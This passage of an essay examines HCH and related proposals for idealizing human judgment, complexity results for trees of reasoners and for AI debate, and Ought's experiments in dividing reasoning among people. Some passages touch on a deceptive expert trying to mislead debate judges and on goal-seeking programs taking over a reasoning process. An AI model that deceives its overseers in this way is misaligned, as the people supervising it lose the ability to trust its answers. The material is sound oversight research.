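For *n* = 500, a rate of 1% gives a weight of about 0.0066, so harming one person today is as bad as harming 152 people in five hundred years. A rate of 0.1% gives a weight of about 0.61, so harming one person today is as bad as harming fewer than two people then.

Several choices that have nothing obvious to do with future people could move Hugh from one rate to the other:

- **The person.** Developers might copy Hugh, his sister, or Hugh twenty years later.
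- **The time limit.** With an hour, a copy may fall back on the feeling that distant things matter less. With a week, it may find the argument that distance in time is no more relevant than distance in space, and with a month, the best objections to that argument.
- **The instructions.** Developers might tell copies to prefer simple principles or to hold on to strong intuitions. Carlsmith points out that simplicity is a virtue in science because simple theories often turn out to be true. If no independent truth about values exists, it's unclear why simplicity should count there.
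- **The messages.** A vivid description of a future famine may move a reader in a way that a six-word summary can't.

With three options for each, there are already 81 versions of HCH. Christiano's definition gives a precise procedure once someone has picked a version, but it doesn't specify which one to pick. Whoever picks may settle the question about future people without considering it.

The best reply, which Carlsmith takes seriously, is that most of the versions might agree. He doubts that many of his plausible idealized selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so he can call that a mistake without knowing which self is the right one. All 81 trees might likewise give the answer that it would be wrong to poison the oceans for a slightly cheaper phone, even if they give different yearly rates. HCH is therefore most trustworthy on questions where changing its settings changes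 the answer least, but a developer who ran only one version couldn't tell whether a question was one of these.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to expect disagreement to persist. It argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values as the need arises, and that some values may have no common scale. If so, Hugh may have no set way to weigh his daughters against strangers in the year 2500 until someone asks him for one, and a tree that returned a single number would impose one on him.

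### Good enough to choose the next procedure

Christiano, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, agreed with much of it, including that "what an idealized version of me would judge good" doesn't really work as a definition of what is good. He still thought it was a useful rule for people who are poorly placed to work out what is good directly, such as people busy preventing a catastrophe or competing with each other. They can often imagine conditions in which they would trust their own judgment more, and in which they could also choose better how to continue.

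His solution to the problem of self-approving procedures is to change the procedure in small steps, with each version approving the next. Hugh could ask the tree "What should I use instead of you?" It might tell him to double the time limit. The new tree might tell him to add someone who disagrees with him about future people, and that mixed tree might rewrite the instructions. On this defence, the first version can fall short of the ideal as long as it is good enough to recognize an improvement and avoid disastrous changes.

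This seems to me a strong defence of HCH as a starting point for building something, but accepting it means giving up the claim that one particular tree defines Hugh's considered judgment. Christiano expected the rule to lose most of its value after a few steps, once people had fixed the most obvious and urgent problems. The hard questions about which idealization is best would then return. He also said that even the early steps involve value judgments, because a person has conflicting desires and any change in their situation can strengthen some and weaken others.

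Deliberating in small steps also doesn't guarantee a single conclusion. In an exchange with Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, Christiano described his approach as letting people deliberate until one can expect their views to have "converged adequately". Kosoy had imagined an alien species that considers red cubes sacred and blue eggs abhorrent, and can't agree about blue cubes. She supposed that, with enough time, the aliens would decide that blue cubes are sacred, in which case it hardly matters where they begin. But if their verdict depends on which argument they hear first, two groups of aliens could reach opposite conclusions even though everyone approved of every step.

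Participants in another discussion asked whether people should leave such problems to their wiser successors. One argued that we can already describe ways for the process to fail, such as a strange environment that gradually warps the people in it, so we can't treat its output as correct by definition. Another replied that the people inside could think of the same dangers, and could isolate part of the process and inspect it from outside. The first participant worried that the people inside might notice only after they had changed. A third suggested that people need to supply enough of the important warnings at the start for their successors to work out the rest. The first instructions would then be very important, even if later versions replace them.

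### Five ways to weigh future people

Other proposals for idealizing human judgment leave different choices open. The oldest of the four below, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), idealizes humanity as a whole. It imagines people who know more and think faster, and who are also "more the people we wished we were" and have matured together. A powerful AI system would use what it knows about everyone's minds to predict what these idealized people would want, and act on that prediction.

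The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have discussed a "long reflection" by a whole society. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then spend a long time, perhaps many centuries, debating what kind of future to create before doing anything irreversible.

Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, proposed the question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI. A real person receives a computer file containing a question and, after a fixed interval such as a few days, saves a file containing an answer. The AI system's goal refers to what the answer file would have contained if the question file had been different. An answer can include notes for another interval, so the person's deliberation can continue over any number of intervals.

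The chain of delegation comes from an appendix to the Alignment Research Center's 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge. Christiano returned to indirect normativity for that project. In the chain, a person chooses someone slightly better placed to judge than they are, such as themselves after a quiet week somewhere safe. That person then chooses someone slightly better placed still, and so on.

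| Proposal | Who thinks | For how long | What it idealizes | What a real person could do and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCH | Copies of one person | Days each, with no limit on the total | The supply of perfect copies | One copy's work, given the replies from below |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | All of humanity, as an AI predicts it | As long as the prediction stays reliable | Knowledge, speed, character and shared growth | Conclusions close enough to present views to explain |
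| Long reflection | A real society | Perhaps centuries | Safety and freedom from urgent pressure | Their own part in a public debate |
| QACI | One person, in many hypothetical intervals | Days each, with no limit on the number | The ability to replay the interval with new questions | The original interval |
| Chain of delegation | A series of people, each chosen by the last | A short time each | Safety and surroundings | The choice of the next person |

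HCH would probably split the question of how much future people matter into smaller questions. One copy of Hugh might consider whether a harm is less bad because it happens later, and another whether someone who never exists has lost anything. Hugh could consider either question himself, and he could read the reasoning behind any single reply. But a Hugh who feels nothing for strangers may never ask the copies below him to consider strangers' interests.

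QACI has the same weakness, and it is harder to check. The person actually answers one question, but everything after that is a prediction about files that never existed. Leake's relay does keep the thinking in a single sequence, since each interval can continue from the last one's notes, whereas HCH divides the same work among many branches that are combined only through summaries.

Yudkowsky's proposal is the only one of the five with explicit rules for cases in which reflection has no definite result. He calls the unpredictability of someone's extrapolated wishes "spread", the degree to which they contradict each other "muddle", and the difficulty of explaining them to the person today "distance". All three reduce the weight given to a wish, and they do so more for "do this" than for "don't do that". In his example, our distant future selves have an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake enormously,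 for reasons we can't understand. This is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

Applied to future people, this would make it fairly easy for humanity's extrapolated wishes to block a project that risked extinction, but a demand that everyone alive give up half their income for later generations would need much wider agreement. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to predict, the AI system should stop rather than guess. Yudkowsky admitted that his three measures were makeshift and expected to replace them. A designer could still borrow the idea for HCH by having the tree report how much its answer changes when its settings change.

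In a long reflection, some future people would take part, because generations would be born while it went on. Participants could also criticize each other's arguments in public, which no hypothetical process allows. However, a society that puts off its biggest decisions for centuries has already decided to give later generations considerable weight. It also gets only one attempt, so nobody would learn whether a slightly different debate would have reached a different conclusion.

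The chain of delegation requires the least from the person who starts it. Hugh can start it without knowing how much future people matter. He only has to judge whether a slightly later or safer version of himself would be in a better position to think about the question, and he has real experience with that kind of judgment. But he can check only the first link directly, and he needs an honest AI system to tell him about the others. He could also choose each successor partly because they share his present opinion, and then the chain would never take him far from it.

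### Someone has to decide

The remaining problem Carlsmith raises is passivity. Suppose Hugh believes that he should do whatever he would do if he knew everything, and then he learns everything. By his own standard, he should now do whatever he would do in his current situation, so he still has to make up his mind.

A copy in HCH faces the same loop if it answers "What do I value?" by asking the machine. In chess, the copies at the bottom end the loop by looking at the board. But if a copy at the bottom has to say how much a stranger in the year 2500 matters, it may find that no further fact settles the question and just choose an answer. The copy above includes that answer in a summary, and several levels up, the top copy reads it as a discovery. Hugh may then feel bound by a decision that one copy made because it was running out of time.

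Carlsmith recommends treating idealized selves as advisors. When a friend was upset that his idealized self might turn out to be someone like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self and everything it wanted. Carlsmith also trusts advisors more when he can understand them. He likes to imagine a ghost of himself who can go anywhere and see anything but is not much smarter than he is. He becomes less confident in the ghost's values as he imagines it building a civilization and growing stranger.

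HCH does fairly well by this standard, because its members are ordinary Hughs. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) proposes a related test for an ideal advisor's advice, that someone the person has good reason to trust could see why it makes sense. His example is an advisor who converts to a religion, which the facts permit but don't require, and now wants the original person to convert too. The original person can reasonably refuse. If a tree sends up its reasons along with its conclusions, Hugh could see which steps the facts required and where a copy made a choice that the facts only permitted.

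How far Hugh should defer to the tree then depends partly on how much he already believes. Lukas Gloor, who writes about moral philosophy, made this point in reply to people who think it is always rational to bet that reflection converges. They argue that one gains by following the procedures if they converge and loses nothing if they don't, because all outcomes are then equally good. Gloor disagreed that nothing is lost when they don't converge. If Hugh has no settled view about future people, he risks little by adopting the tree's answer. But if he is certain that people in the year 2500 matter as much as his daughters, he could give up that conviction because of how someone set the time limit.

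## What a tree of time-limited reasoners can work out in principle

To work out exactly how hard a question HCH could answer, theorists replace Hugh with a program that has to finish quickly. This sets aside whether HCH reveals his one true judgment.

### Polynomial time, PSPACE and EXP

"Quickly" here means in polynomial time. A procedure runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes is at most a constant times a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³, where *n* is the length of the question. Sorting a list of names takes polynomial time, but trying every combination of *n* on/off switches doesn't, because there are 2ⁿ combinations. When *n* is 100, *n*³ is a million, but 2¹⁰⁰ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that tried a billion combinations a second would need about 40 trillion years.

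Computer scientists sort problems into classes by what it takes to solve them:

- **P** contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time.
- **PSPACE** contains those that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- **EXP** contains those that a program can solve in exponential time, which means at most 2 to the power of some polynomial in *n*.

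PSPACE contains P. EXP contains PSPACE because a memory of *m* bits has only 2ᵐ possible states, and a program that returns to an earlier state loops forever. Mathematicians have proved that EXP is larger than P. Most expect PSPACE to be larger than P too, but nobody has proved it.

### A game with three switches

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses these classes to estimate how much a human judge could learn from two competing AI systems. It replaces the judge with a polynomial-time program and shows that debate could then answer any question in PSPACE. A tree can do the same, and a small game shows why.

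Ann sets the first of three switches, then Ben sets the second, then Ann sets the third. A lamp lights if at least one of the first two switches is on and the last two are in different positions. The question is whether Ann can make sure the lamp lights.

Each copy in the tree receives the settings so far. If all three switches are set, it checks whether the lamp is lit. Otherwise it asks one copy whether Ann can get the lamp lit if the next switch is on, and another whether she can if it is off. On Ann's turn it answers "yes" if either reply is "yes", and on Ben's turn only if both are. If Ann leaves the first switch off, Ben can keep the lamp dark by leaving the second off too. If she turns the first switch on, she can light the lamp by setting the third switch opposite to Ben's. The top copy therefore answers "yes", after 15 copies have each done a few seconds of work.

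With *n* switches, the tree has *n* + 1 levels and 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 copies. A hundred switches would take about 2.5 × 10³⁰ copies, but each would read at most a hundred settings and two replies. One computer could get the same answer with very little memory by exploring one branch at a time and erasing its notes on each branch once it had that branch's answer. A tree with a polynomial number of levels can therefore solve only problems in PSPACE. It can solve all of them, because one can restate any PSPACE problem as a game of this kind, with a polynomial number of moves and a quick way to check who won.

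Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers with up to *n* binary digits. In a tree, each copy splits its range of numbers in half and adds the counts for the two halves, and each copy at the bottom tests a single number. A debate follows only one path through this tree. One debater, Alice, states the count for the full range and for the lower half. If she is lying about the total, she must be lying about one of the halves, so the other debater, Bob, says which. They keep halving until they disagree about one number, which the judge tests. For numbers of up to 100 binary digits, this takes about a hundred rounds instead of 10³⁰ copies. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, have since studied how few bits of a debate the judge needs to inspect.

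### Trees with no limit on depth

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Evan Hubinger asked what HCH could do with no limit on the number of levels. He assumed that the person can reliably solve every problem in P and nothing harder. He also assumed that training produces an optimal model, which gives exactly the answers HCH would give, and that the person can consult it instantly. Hubinger says HCH "accesses" a class if, for each problem in the class, the person has a strategy that makes the optimal model's answer correct, even if the person can't check that answer. His results are all lower bounds, so HCH might be able to do more.

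Hubinger's first proof used Christiano's method for long computations, in which each copy advances a program by one step and passes on the contents of its memory. Since the memory has to fit in a message, this method only reaches PSPACE. Soon afterwards, in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, he showed that weak HCH can also carry out computations that use far more memory than any copy could read.

The trick is to ask about one small piece of the memory at a time. For example, the memory could be an endless row of lamps that update once a second. A lamp is on if exactly one of its two neighbours was on a second earlier. At the start, only lamp 0 is on.

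Suppose a copy has to say whether lamp 1 is on after three seconds. It asks other copies whether lamps 0 and 2 were on after two seconds. The copy working on lamp 0 learns that both neighbours were on after one second, so lamp 0 was off. The copy working on lamp 2 learns that lamp 1 was on and lamp 3 was off, so lamp 2 was on. Lamp 1 therefore had exactly one lit neighbour, and the top copy can answer "on" without any copy having looked at the whole row.

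Hubinger's proof does this for a Turing machine, where the copies must also track which part of the memory the machine is working on. The questions can contain enormous numbers, but these are short to write in binary, where a trillion takes only 40 digits. A computation with 2ⁿ steps therefore needs questions not much longer than *n* digits, though its tree has about 2ⁿ levels. Weak HCH can't do better than EXP on well-founded questions, because only exponentially many questions are short enough to ask, and a single computer could work out each answer once and store it.

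Pointers remove this limit. In strong HCH, a copy can hold one piece of the memory and two pointers, one to everything left of that piece and one to everything right of it. This lets the copy advance the machine by a step without knowing how much memory there is. Hubinger concluded that strong HCH accesses R, the class of all problems that some program can solve with unlimited time and memory.

| Who answers | Class | What each copy works with |
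|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | P | The whole problem |
| A tree with a polynomial number of levels | PSPACE | One position and the replies about the next ones |
| Weak HCH with unlimited levels | At least EXP | One piece of a large memory |
| Strong HCH with unlimited levels | At least R | One piece and pointers to the rest |

### A tree of clerks

These results are impressive, but each copy in them only applies a rule that somebody else worked out in advance, so a tree of economists would return the same answers as a tree of bank tellers. The proofs are therefore poor evidence for HCH as a definition of Hugh's judgment, because the answers don't depend on Hugh.

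The proofs also start from a program that already solves the problem. A commenter on Hubinger's first post pointed out that a program can print a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem almost instantly if someone has stored the proof inside it, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to find one. A question like whether to have children doesn't belong to any complexity class, because nobody has defined which answers are correct.

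People's abilities also don't match those of a polynomial-time program. Another commenter said he could solve small examples of a logic puzzle that is very hard in general, but couldn't multiply a trillion numbers together, although multiplication is in P. Complexity classes describe how the work grows with problem size, but a person has a fixed number of hours.

Hubinger replied that he had assumed what he needed for the proofs, and that it was reasonable to treat the proofs as analogies. Irving and colleagues described their own results as "analogies only". The commenter found the analogy for debate more convincing because he expected real debaters to narrow down their disagreements as Alice and Bob do, but didn't expect real people to simulate Turing machines.

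*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later paper on debate, treats human judgment as an oracle instead of comparing it to a program. The oracle is a black box that can answer questions about individual steps of a computation. If a computation can be checked by asking the oracle enough questions, then a debate between two AI systems can check it with a small, fixed number of questions, however long the computation is. Treating judgment as an oracle is closer to how developers would use people, but it still takes the person's answers as the standard of what is correct.

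### One mistake in a thousand

Real copies would make mistakes. A tree with four levels and ten questions per copy has 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 copies. If each copy errs with probability 0.1%, and any error spoils the result, the tree is right with probability

0.999¹¹¹¹ ≈ 0.33.

Now give each copy's job to three copies who work independently, and use the majority answer. A job goes wrong only if at least two of the three err, which has probability

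3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003.

Having three copies vote on each job cuts the chance of any failure across 1,111 jobs from 67% to about 0.3%. Larger trees need few extra votes. The ten-level tree with 1,111,111,111 copies would almost certainly fail without voting, but with nine copies voting on each job, its chance of failure would be about 0.01%.

It's also pessimistic to assume that any error spoils the result. In the switch game, suppose a copy wrongly reports that the lamp stays dark when the settings are off, on, off. The top copy's answer doesn't change, because Ben can win that branch anyway by leaving the second switch off.

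As in the chess example, the doubtful assumption is that copies err independently. Suppose that one error in ten is a mistake every copy would make on that question. Voting can't remove these shared errors, so even if they occur independently across jobs, the 1,111-job tree fails about 11% of the time with three copies per job, and using nine barely helps. If half of the errors are shared, the failure rate is about 43%, and adding copies again makes almost no difference.

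It also matters which questions people get wrong. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes a debate for cases where a person errs on at most a small fraction of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Alice makes an argument and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may replace up to that fraction of the person's answers with anything he likes, and Alice wins only if her argument still holds.

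It is hard to choose which set of questions to use when measuring the fraction. Someone may be right about 99.9% of the questions people ordinarily ask and wrong about most of those that arise in a debate between capable AI systems. HCH has the same problem. Hugh may be a good judge of whether to lend money to a friend, but in a tree working on a question about future generations, a million copies of him might have to answer questions about people who will never exist.

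A commenter asked how to measure the error rate on questions that have no independent source of correct answers. The reply was that people can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on larger teams with more expertise and time, and then compare the original answers with those. That could work for checking code, but it is less useful for a definition of Hugh's considered judgment, because a more expert team may simply have different values.

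### The four-year-old and the adult

Outside a proof, nobody gives Hugh the right procedure, so he has to find one himself. The four-year-old in Christiano's example, whose copies were no help with political economy, couldn't do this. Christiano recognized this as a problem for his definition. If the process wouldn't have helped a less capable version of Hugh, a more capable version might conclude that the process was fine but Hugh wasn't smart enough to carry it out.

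Christiano thinks there may be a threshold for reasoners, as there is for computers. A pocket calculator can't play chess, but any programmable computer with enough memory can run any program that another computer can, though perhaps more slowly. He calls the corresponding property of a reasoner universality. A universal reasoner who can consult unlimited copies of themselves is no longer held back by their own limits.

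He thinks there is a good chance that an adult with a few days is past the threshold, because adults know to ask how to approach a question. He considers the difference fairly clear in simple domains, since a four-year-old with unlimited copies would still be terrible at chess while an adult would probably play perfectly. Checking for errors might create another threshold, which people pass if their checks remove more mistakes than they add.

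Chess is good evidence that there is a threshold for following rules and that most adults have passed it. It seems much weaker evidence of a threshold for judging economic arguments, because we have no example of a person who has clearly passed such a threshold. We may feel that we're missing nothing important, but a ten-year-old who has learned to ask what the experts think might feel the same.

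Christiano later tried to define universality more precisely in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019). He compares a question-answering system *A*, such as HCH, with a computation *C*, such as a trained neural network. Even if *C* doesn't output its beliefs, one can often infer them from its behaviour. For example, if a chess program gives up a pawn to gain time, one might infer what it believes a pawn is worth. Christiano wants *A* to be better informed than *C* under every reasonable way of inferring *C*'s beliefs.

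He defines "better informed" from the viewpoint of an observer. Let E be the observer's expectations, E₁ those of *A* and E₂ those of *C*. Then *A* dominates *C* if, for every quantity *X* and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of expectations,

E[*X* | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[*X*] | Φ(E₁, E₂)].

In other words, the observer still trusts *A* no matter what they learn about the beliefs of *A* and *C*. If HCH's estimate is that a law will lower rents by 5% and a neural network's estimate is 2%, an observer who sees both should expect 5%. HCH is universal if it dominates every computation when given a somewhat larger budget than that computation.

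Whether *A* is universal depends heavily on the observer, because *A* has to know everything the observer knows. Christiano noted that a debate with Alice as the judge can't be universal from his own viewpoint unless he thinks Alice knows everything he does. A commenter gave the extreme case of an observer who has just thought of a random number, which no *A* could know. Christiano hoped for a better definition, based on which beliefs are justified, but saw no immediate way to get one.

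A tree of Hugh's copies seems to do well when Hugh himself is the observer. But Christiano didn't expect the tree to be universal if copies could receive arbitrarily complicated messages, because some messages would probably make them behave badly. If developers restrict the messages, the copies lose the know-how that Wei Dai worried about, and the tree no longer knows everything Hugh knows. One would then have to judge the tree from the viewpoint of a similarly restricted Hugh, and explain why the real Hugh should be satisfied with that. Christiano thought this approach was probably all right, but subtle.

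Christiano worried most about computations that work for reasons nobody understands. If a program makes good predictions by deducing them from a few axioms, copies of the human can follow the deductions, see that the axioms explain past observations, and start using the axioms themselves. His harder example is a program that forecasts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers under certain constraints and reading the forecast from one corner. If the forecasts are good, the rest of the table may also contain accurate information about the world, but nobody knows what the other numbers mean.

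The copies would have to search for labels that explain both the constraints and the program's success. Christiano hoped this search wouldn't be much harder than finding the program, though he called the discussion speculative. If the search is much harder, an AI system could know things that the tree supervising it doesn't, as in Zhu's example of a machine that reasons like Ramanujan.

### What logical induction guarantees

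Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational reasoning, compared HCH with logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. In this theory, simple programs called traders buy and sell bets on the claims, and the prices serve as probabilities. The prices are rational if no trader that runs fast enough can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

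To compare HCH with logical induction, Demski describes HCH as a program with an oracle that reports what other programs with the same oracle would output, with limits on each program's running time and on the number of calls. On this view, the whole tree corresponds to a single moment in the process of logical induction. The tree may contain an enormous amount of thought, but all of it comes from one fixed person who never learns a better way to answer questions.

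Suppose the tree gives a 60% chance that a law will lower rents, and when someone asks the question the other way round, it gives a 60% chance that the law won't. Anyone could sell it both bets for 60 cents each, collect $1.20, and pay out $1 whatever happens. Traders in a logical inductor would profit from prices like these until the prices changed. The tree could make the same mistake every time, because it always starts from the same Hugh, who has no memory of earlier losses.

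Demski notes that a logical inductor provably trusts its future opinions more than its present ones. There is no similar theorem for HCH. Letting Hugh consult HCH doesn't improve on HCH, since Hugh consulting HCH is just HCH. One could try to show that a tree deserves more trust with each added level, for example that three levels deserve more than two, but the argument would need assumptions about Hugh.

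A commenter answered that logical induction learns by trial and error. It works eventually, but it optimizes for whatever the test rewards, and programs with their own goals may take control of it before it becomes reliable. The commenter said deliberation can preserve the original person's aims, but "who knows if it works". Demski thought the two differed less sharply, because people who deliberate also revise their beliefs, and resistance to exploitation is a reasonable standard for those revisions. He suggested assuming that a person's deliberation eventually notices and repairs any inconsistency a fast program could exploit, and left open whether this would give HCH guarantees similar to those of logical induction.

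## Experiments in dividing reasoning between people

A proof can assume that every copy knows how to split its question, but finding out whether real people can do it requires giving them a problem and a time limit. In 2017 Buck Shlegeris, a programmer who had been reading Christiano's posts, suggested doing this as a game.

### Ten minutes each

Shlegeris called the game relay programming. The first player receives a problem by email, works on it for ten minutes, and then writes an email to the second player. New players continue in the same way until somebody solves the problem.

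Shlegeris's example came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing short programs. The digits of 41,063,625, which is 345³, can be rearranged to form two other cubes. The task is to find the smallest cube whose digits can be arranged to form exactly five cubes. He was 75% confident that he could solve this in five hours, but he didn't expect to get far in ten minutes. He imagined the players keeping a list of tasks at the top of the email. The first player might think of three approaches and ask later players to investigate each one, and a player after them would read their summaries and choose an approach.

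He wanted to know how much slower this would be than working alone, and how the slowdown would change with the length of a turn. Ten-second turns seemed impossible to him, and two-week turns quite a bit easier. He expected the answer to depend on the task. Building the visible part of a web app might take less than twice as long, because a programmer can often improve the previous person's code without knowing much about it. But he doubted that any number of copies of himself, working for ten minutes each without translation software, could translate a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French.

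Ought ran the game from September to November 2018, with a shared document and a code editor instead of email. It also used Project Euler problems, so the players had to work out the mathematics as well as write the program. One problem was to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Ought thought a single player would need 20 to 90 minutes for a typical problem.

Ought first reported that 98 people had spent about 47 hours taking 281 turns on 40 problems and had solved four. Its final count was 103 people and 48 hours, with still only four problems solved.

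Players solved one in ten problems, but the average problem received only seven turns, or about 70 minutes. One person would have needed roughly that long, so most relays stopped before anyone could tell whether they would have succeeded. The 47 hours spent on all the problems, divided by the four solutions, come to almost 12 hours per solved problem, which is between 8 and 35 times as long as one person working alone. This overstates relay's inefficiency, because most of those hours went into problems that nobody finished. Ought didn't run a proper comparison and concluded only that relay was probably less efficient for inexperienced players. The players in this experiment were inexperienced, with an average of fewer than three turns each.

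Some of the failures were also close. After 13 turns on one problem, the players' answer was wrong by only a hundred-millionth.

The longest relay is more discouraging. Forty-one people worked on a problem about numbers that contain all ten digits and whose neighbouring digits differ by one, such as 9,876,543,210. Their program kept a record of which digits a number had used, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as unused, so the program would reject 9,876,543,210 as if it had no 9. The error was still there after the last player's turn. Finding it required understanding both the problem and the code, and ten minutes wasn't long enough to read both.

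### What made a handover work

One player wrote that the relay felt like returning to his own project after a long break. If it wasn't clear from the notes what to do next, he had to spend time working out what earlier players had done. Sometimes he opened a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried, with no clear next step. In a few cases he needed all ten minutes to read it.

He made the most progress when an earlier player had left a specific task. For one problem about prime numbers, an earlier player had written in the notes that the team needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. He could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

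Players also developed habits that nobody had taught them. They labelled their notes and crossed out dead ends so that later players could see what to skip, and some used their turns to tidy a messy document. A reader of the results suggested a rule that every few turns somebody would only organize information, like the editors in the alchemist's story. The player replied that people in at least one relay had already written this idea into their document.

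Ben Goldhaber, who led the experiment, recommended that players be able to hide details the next person doesn't need, and that they decide what form the result will take before handing over a task. For example, "Tell me whether this number is prime" makes clear what the other person should return, unlike "look into primes."

This supports Christiano's view that people can pass on whatever they can state precisely. It also supports the objection about learning, because someone had to understand the whole problem well enough to see that it needed a fast test for primes.

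### Splitting questions into a tree

A relay is a poor model of HCH in one respect, because every player could read the original problem, while most copies in HCH see only the question that another copy sent them. Ought's other app, Mosaic, was closer to HCH. A participant received a question and could split it into smaller ones, without knowing who would answer them or what the rest of the tree contained. By mid-2018, Ought had tried Mosaic only in informal tests with single users, who remembered the questions they had written themselves.

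Late that year, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten people each. In nearly all of them, the participants worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, and usually had 90 seconds for each piece of the work. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one or two hours, or 6 to 24 times as long. They finished only a few of the questions, though Ought expected they could have solved many or all of them with more time.

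Participants found the 90-second limit frantic. Ought came to prefer limiting how much each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters, and letting them think for as long as they liked. This is an important change for HCH because Christiano's definition combines the limit on thinking time with the limit on reading and writing.

Ought tentatively concluded that dividing up the thinking seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and that the sessions probably hadn't reached the hardest part of the problem. Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's chief executive, said the early experiments were small and used people who already knew what amplification was and why it mattered.

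### Judging answers instead of producing them

In March 2019, Ought stopped asking groups to produce answers and started asking them to judge answers that experts had produced. Instead of listing the nouns in a sentence, for example, a participant would decide whether "dog" or "cat" was the better reply to someone who had asked for the list. Ought gave four reasons:

- If an expert or an AI system can already produce good answers, there is no need for a group to reproduce that ability from small pieces.
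- Checking is often easier than solving, as anyone who has done a Sudoku knows.
- Producing an answer to any interesting question took an extremely large tree. Ought had been shrinking its trees by letting people with full information answer the easier branches. If an opponent then picks which branches to expand, looking for one where the method fails, the exercise is already close to judging an expert.
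- Example answers don't tell a model which of its own imperfect attempts is better. A judge's verdict does, so developers can use it as a training signal.

These are good reasons for someone who wants to supervise AI systems. But the new experiments tested a weaker claim than the one implied by using HCH as a definition, because a person may correctly approve an answer they would never have reached, however long they thought.

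In the first version of the new experiment, a judge had to say what a reviewer thought of an album. The judge could read only 650 characters, so never the whole review. Two experts who had read all of it each proposed an answer, but one was trying to trick the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions. The experts' competing answers to each question then went to a new judge, who could ask further questions in the same way. The experts could mislead the judges in any way except by misquoting the review.

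After several months, Ought hadn't shown that judges could reliably find the honest answer. One tree ran for more than two months without producing a verdict, even though 22 people completed 195 pieces of work on its 42 smaller questions. To get trees to finish, Ought let the two experts agree on a single branch to explore and concede the rest.

Ought had also hoped that participants would discover good strategies by playing, but most of what they discovered worked only for this particular game. Christiano and William Saunders, a researcher at Ought, proposed that judges always begin by asking the experts how to choose between the two answers, then follow whatever method they recommended. That opening question is very close to the one Christiano thinks separates an adult from a four-year-old. Ought considered the proposal promising but not sufficient on its own. The test was harsher than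 HCH, though, because one of the two experts answering the question was malicious.

### Film reviews, one step at a time

Ought then tried a simpler experiment, in which an expert wrote out the whole argument in advance and judges checked it in pieces. It published the results in January 2020 (Ought, 2020).

An expert read a film review by the critic Roger Ebert and made a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or at least 90% sure that it was false. Either way, the expert then built an argument for the claim, supporting it with a few smaller claims and each of those with short quotations. A second expert who had also read the review added quotations meant to undermine each step.

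Each judge saw only one step. Some judges saw the main claim and the smaller claims, and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the smaller ones were true. Others saw one smaller claim with its quotations and estimated how likely that claim was. At least four people judged every step. Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

For comparison, Ought also tested the claims with no argument and with a one-step argument that went directly from quotations to the main claim. The full arguments had about four steps on average. The analysis covers 49 claims, 24 of them true, and 2,722 judgments.

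Without an argument, people could not tell true claims from false ones. Their median estimate was 50% for both, and when they had to choose, they were right about only 20 of 51 claims. The arguments helped, and the table gives the best results Ought could get from each version while ensuring that more than 80% of the claims it accepted were true.

| What the judges worked from | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct verdicts |
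|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| A one-step argument | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| A full argument, one step per judge | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The last row is encouraging, because people who had never seen the review, and who each saw only a fragment of the argument, together caught 24 of the 25 false claims. But they also rejected more than half of the true ones. The full arguments did barely better than the one-step arguments, even though some of their judges had more text to read. Ought said that its data don't show a difference between the two. This comparison matters more for HCH, because the tree's answers are supposed to improve as it gets deeper.

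### How much the judges disagreed

Judges who saw the same step often gave completely different estimates. They also tended to believe what they read, and for most steps their average estimate was above 50% even when the claim was false.

Ought therefore had to decide whose estimate to use. It got the best results for full arguments by taking almost the lowest estimate for each step and passing the step if that estimate was above 23%. When Ought used the median estimate and required it to be above 75%, only 55% of the verdicts were correct, and 40% of the accepted claims were false.

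The best rule in effect gives every judge a veto. A full argument received about 32 judgments, so it could pass only if practically none of them was very low. Suppose each judgment on a true claim has a 2.7% chance of being a veto, independently of the others. The chance that the claim survives is then

0.973³² ≈ 0.42,

which matches the 10 out of 24 that Ought accepted. If the experts added one more level, with three smaller claims under each existing one, an argument would have about 13 steps and 98 judgments. The chance of survival would fall to about 7%. Ought hoped eventually to use arguments with five levels, but this rule would reject almost all of them. A larger tree needs judges who agree more, or a better way to combine their estimates.

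### Why they got it wrong

Ought also examined the mistakes made under a rule less strict than the best one. For eight of the nine false claims that passed, the judges had failed to notice that part of the claim had no evidence.

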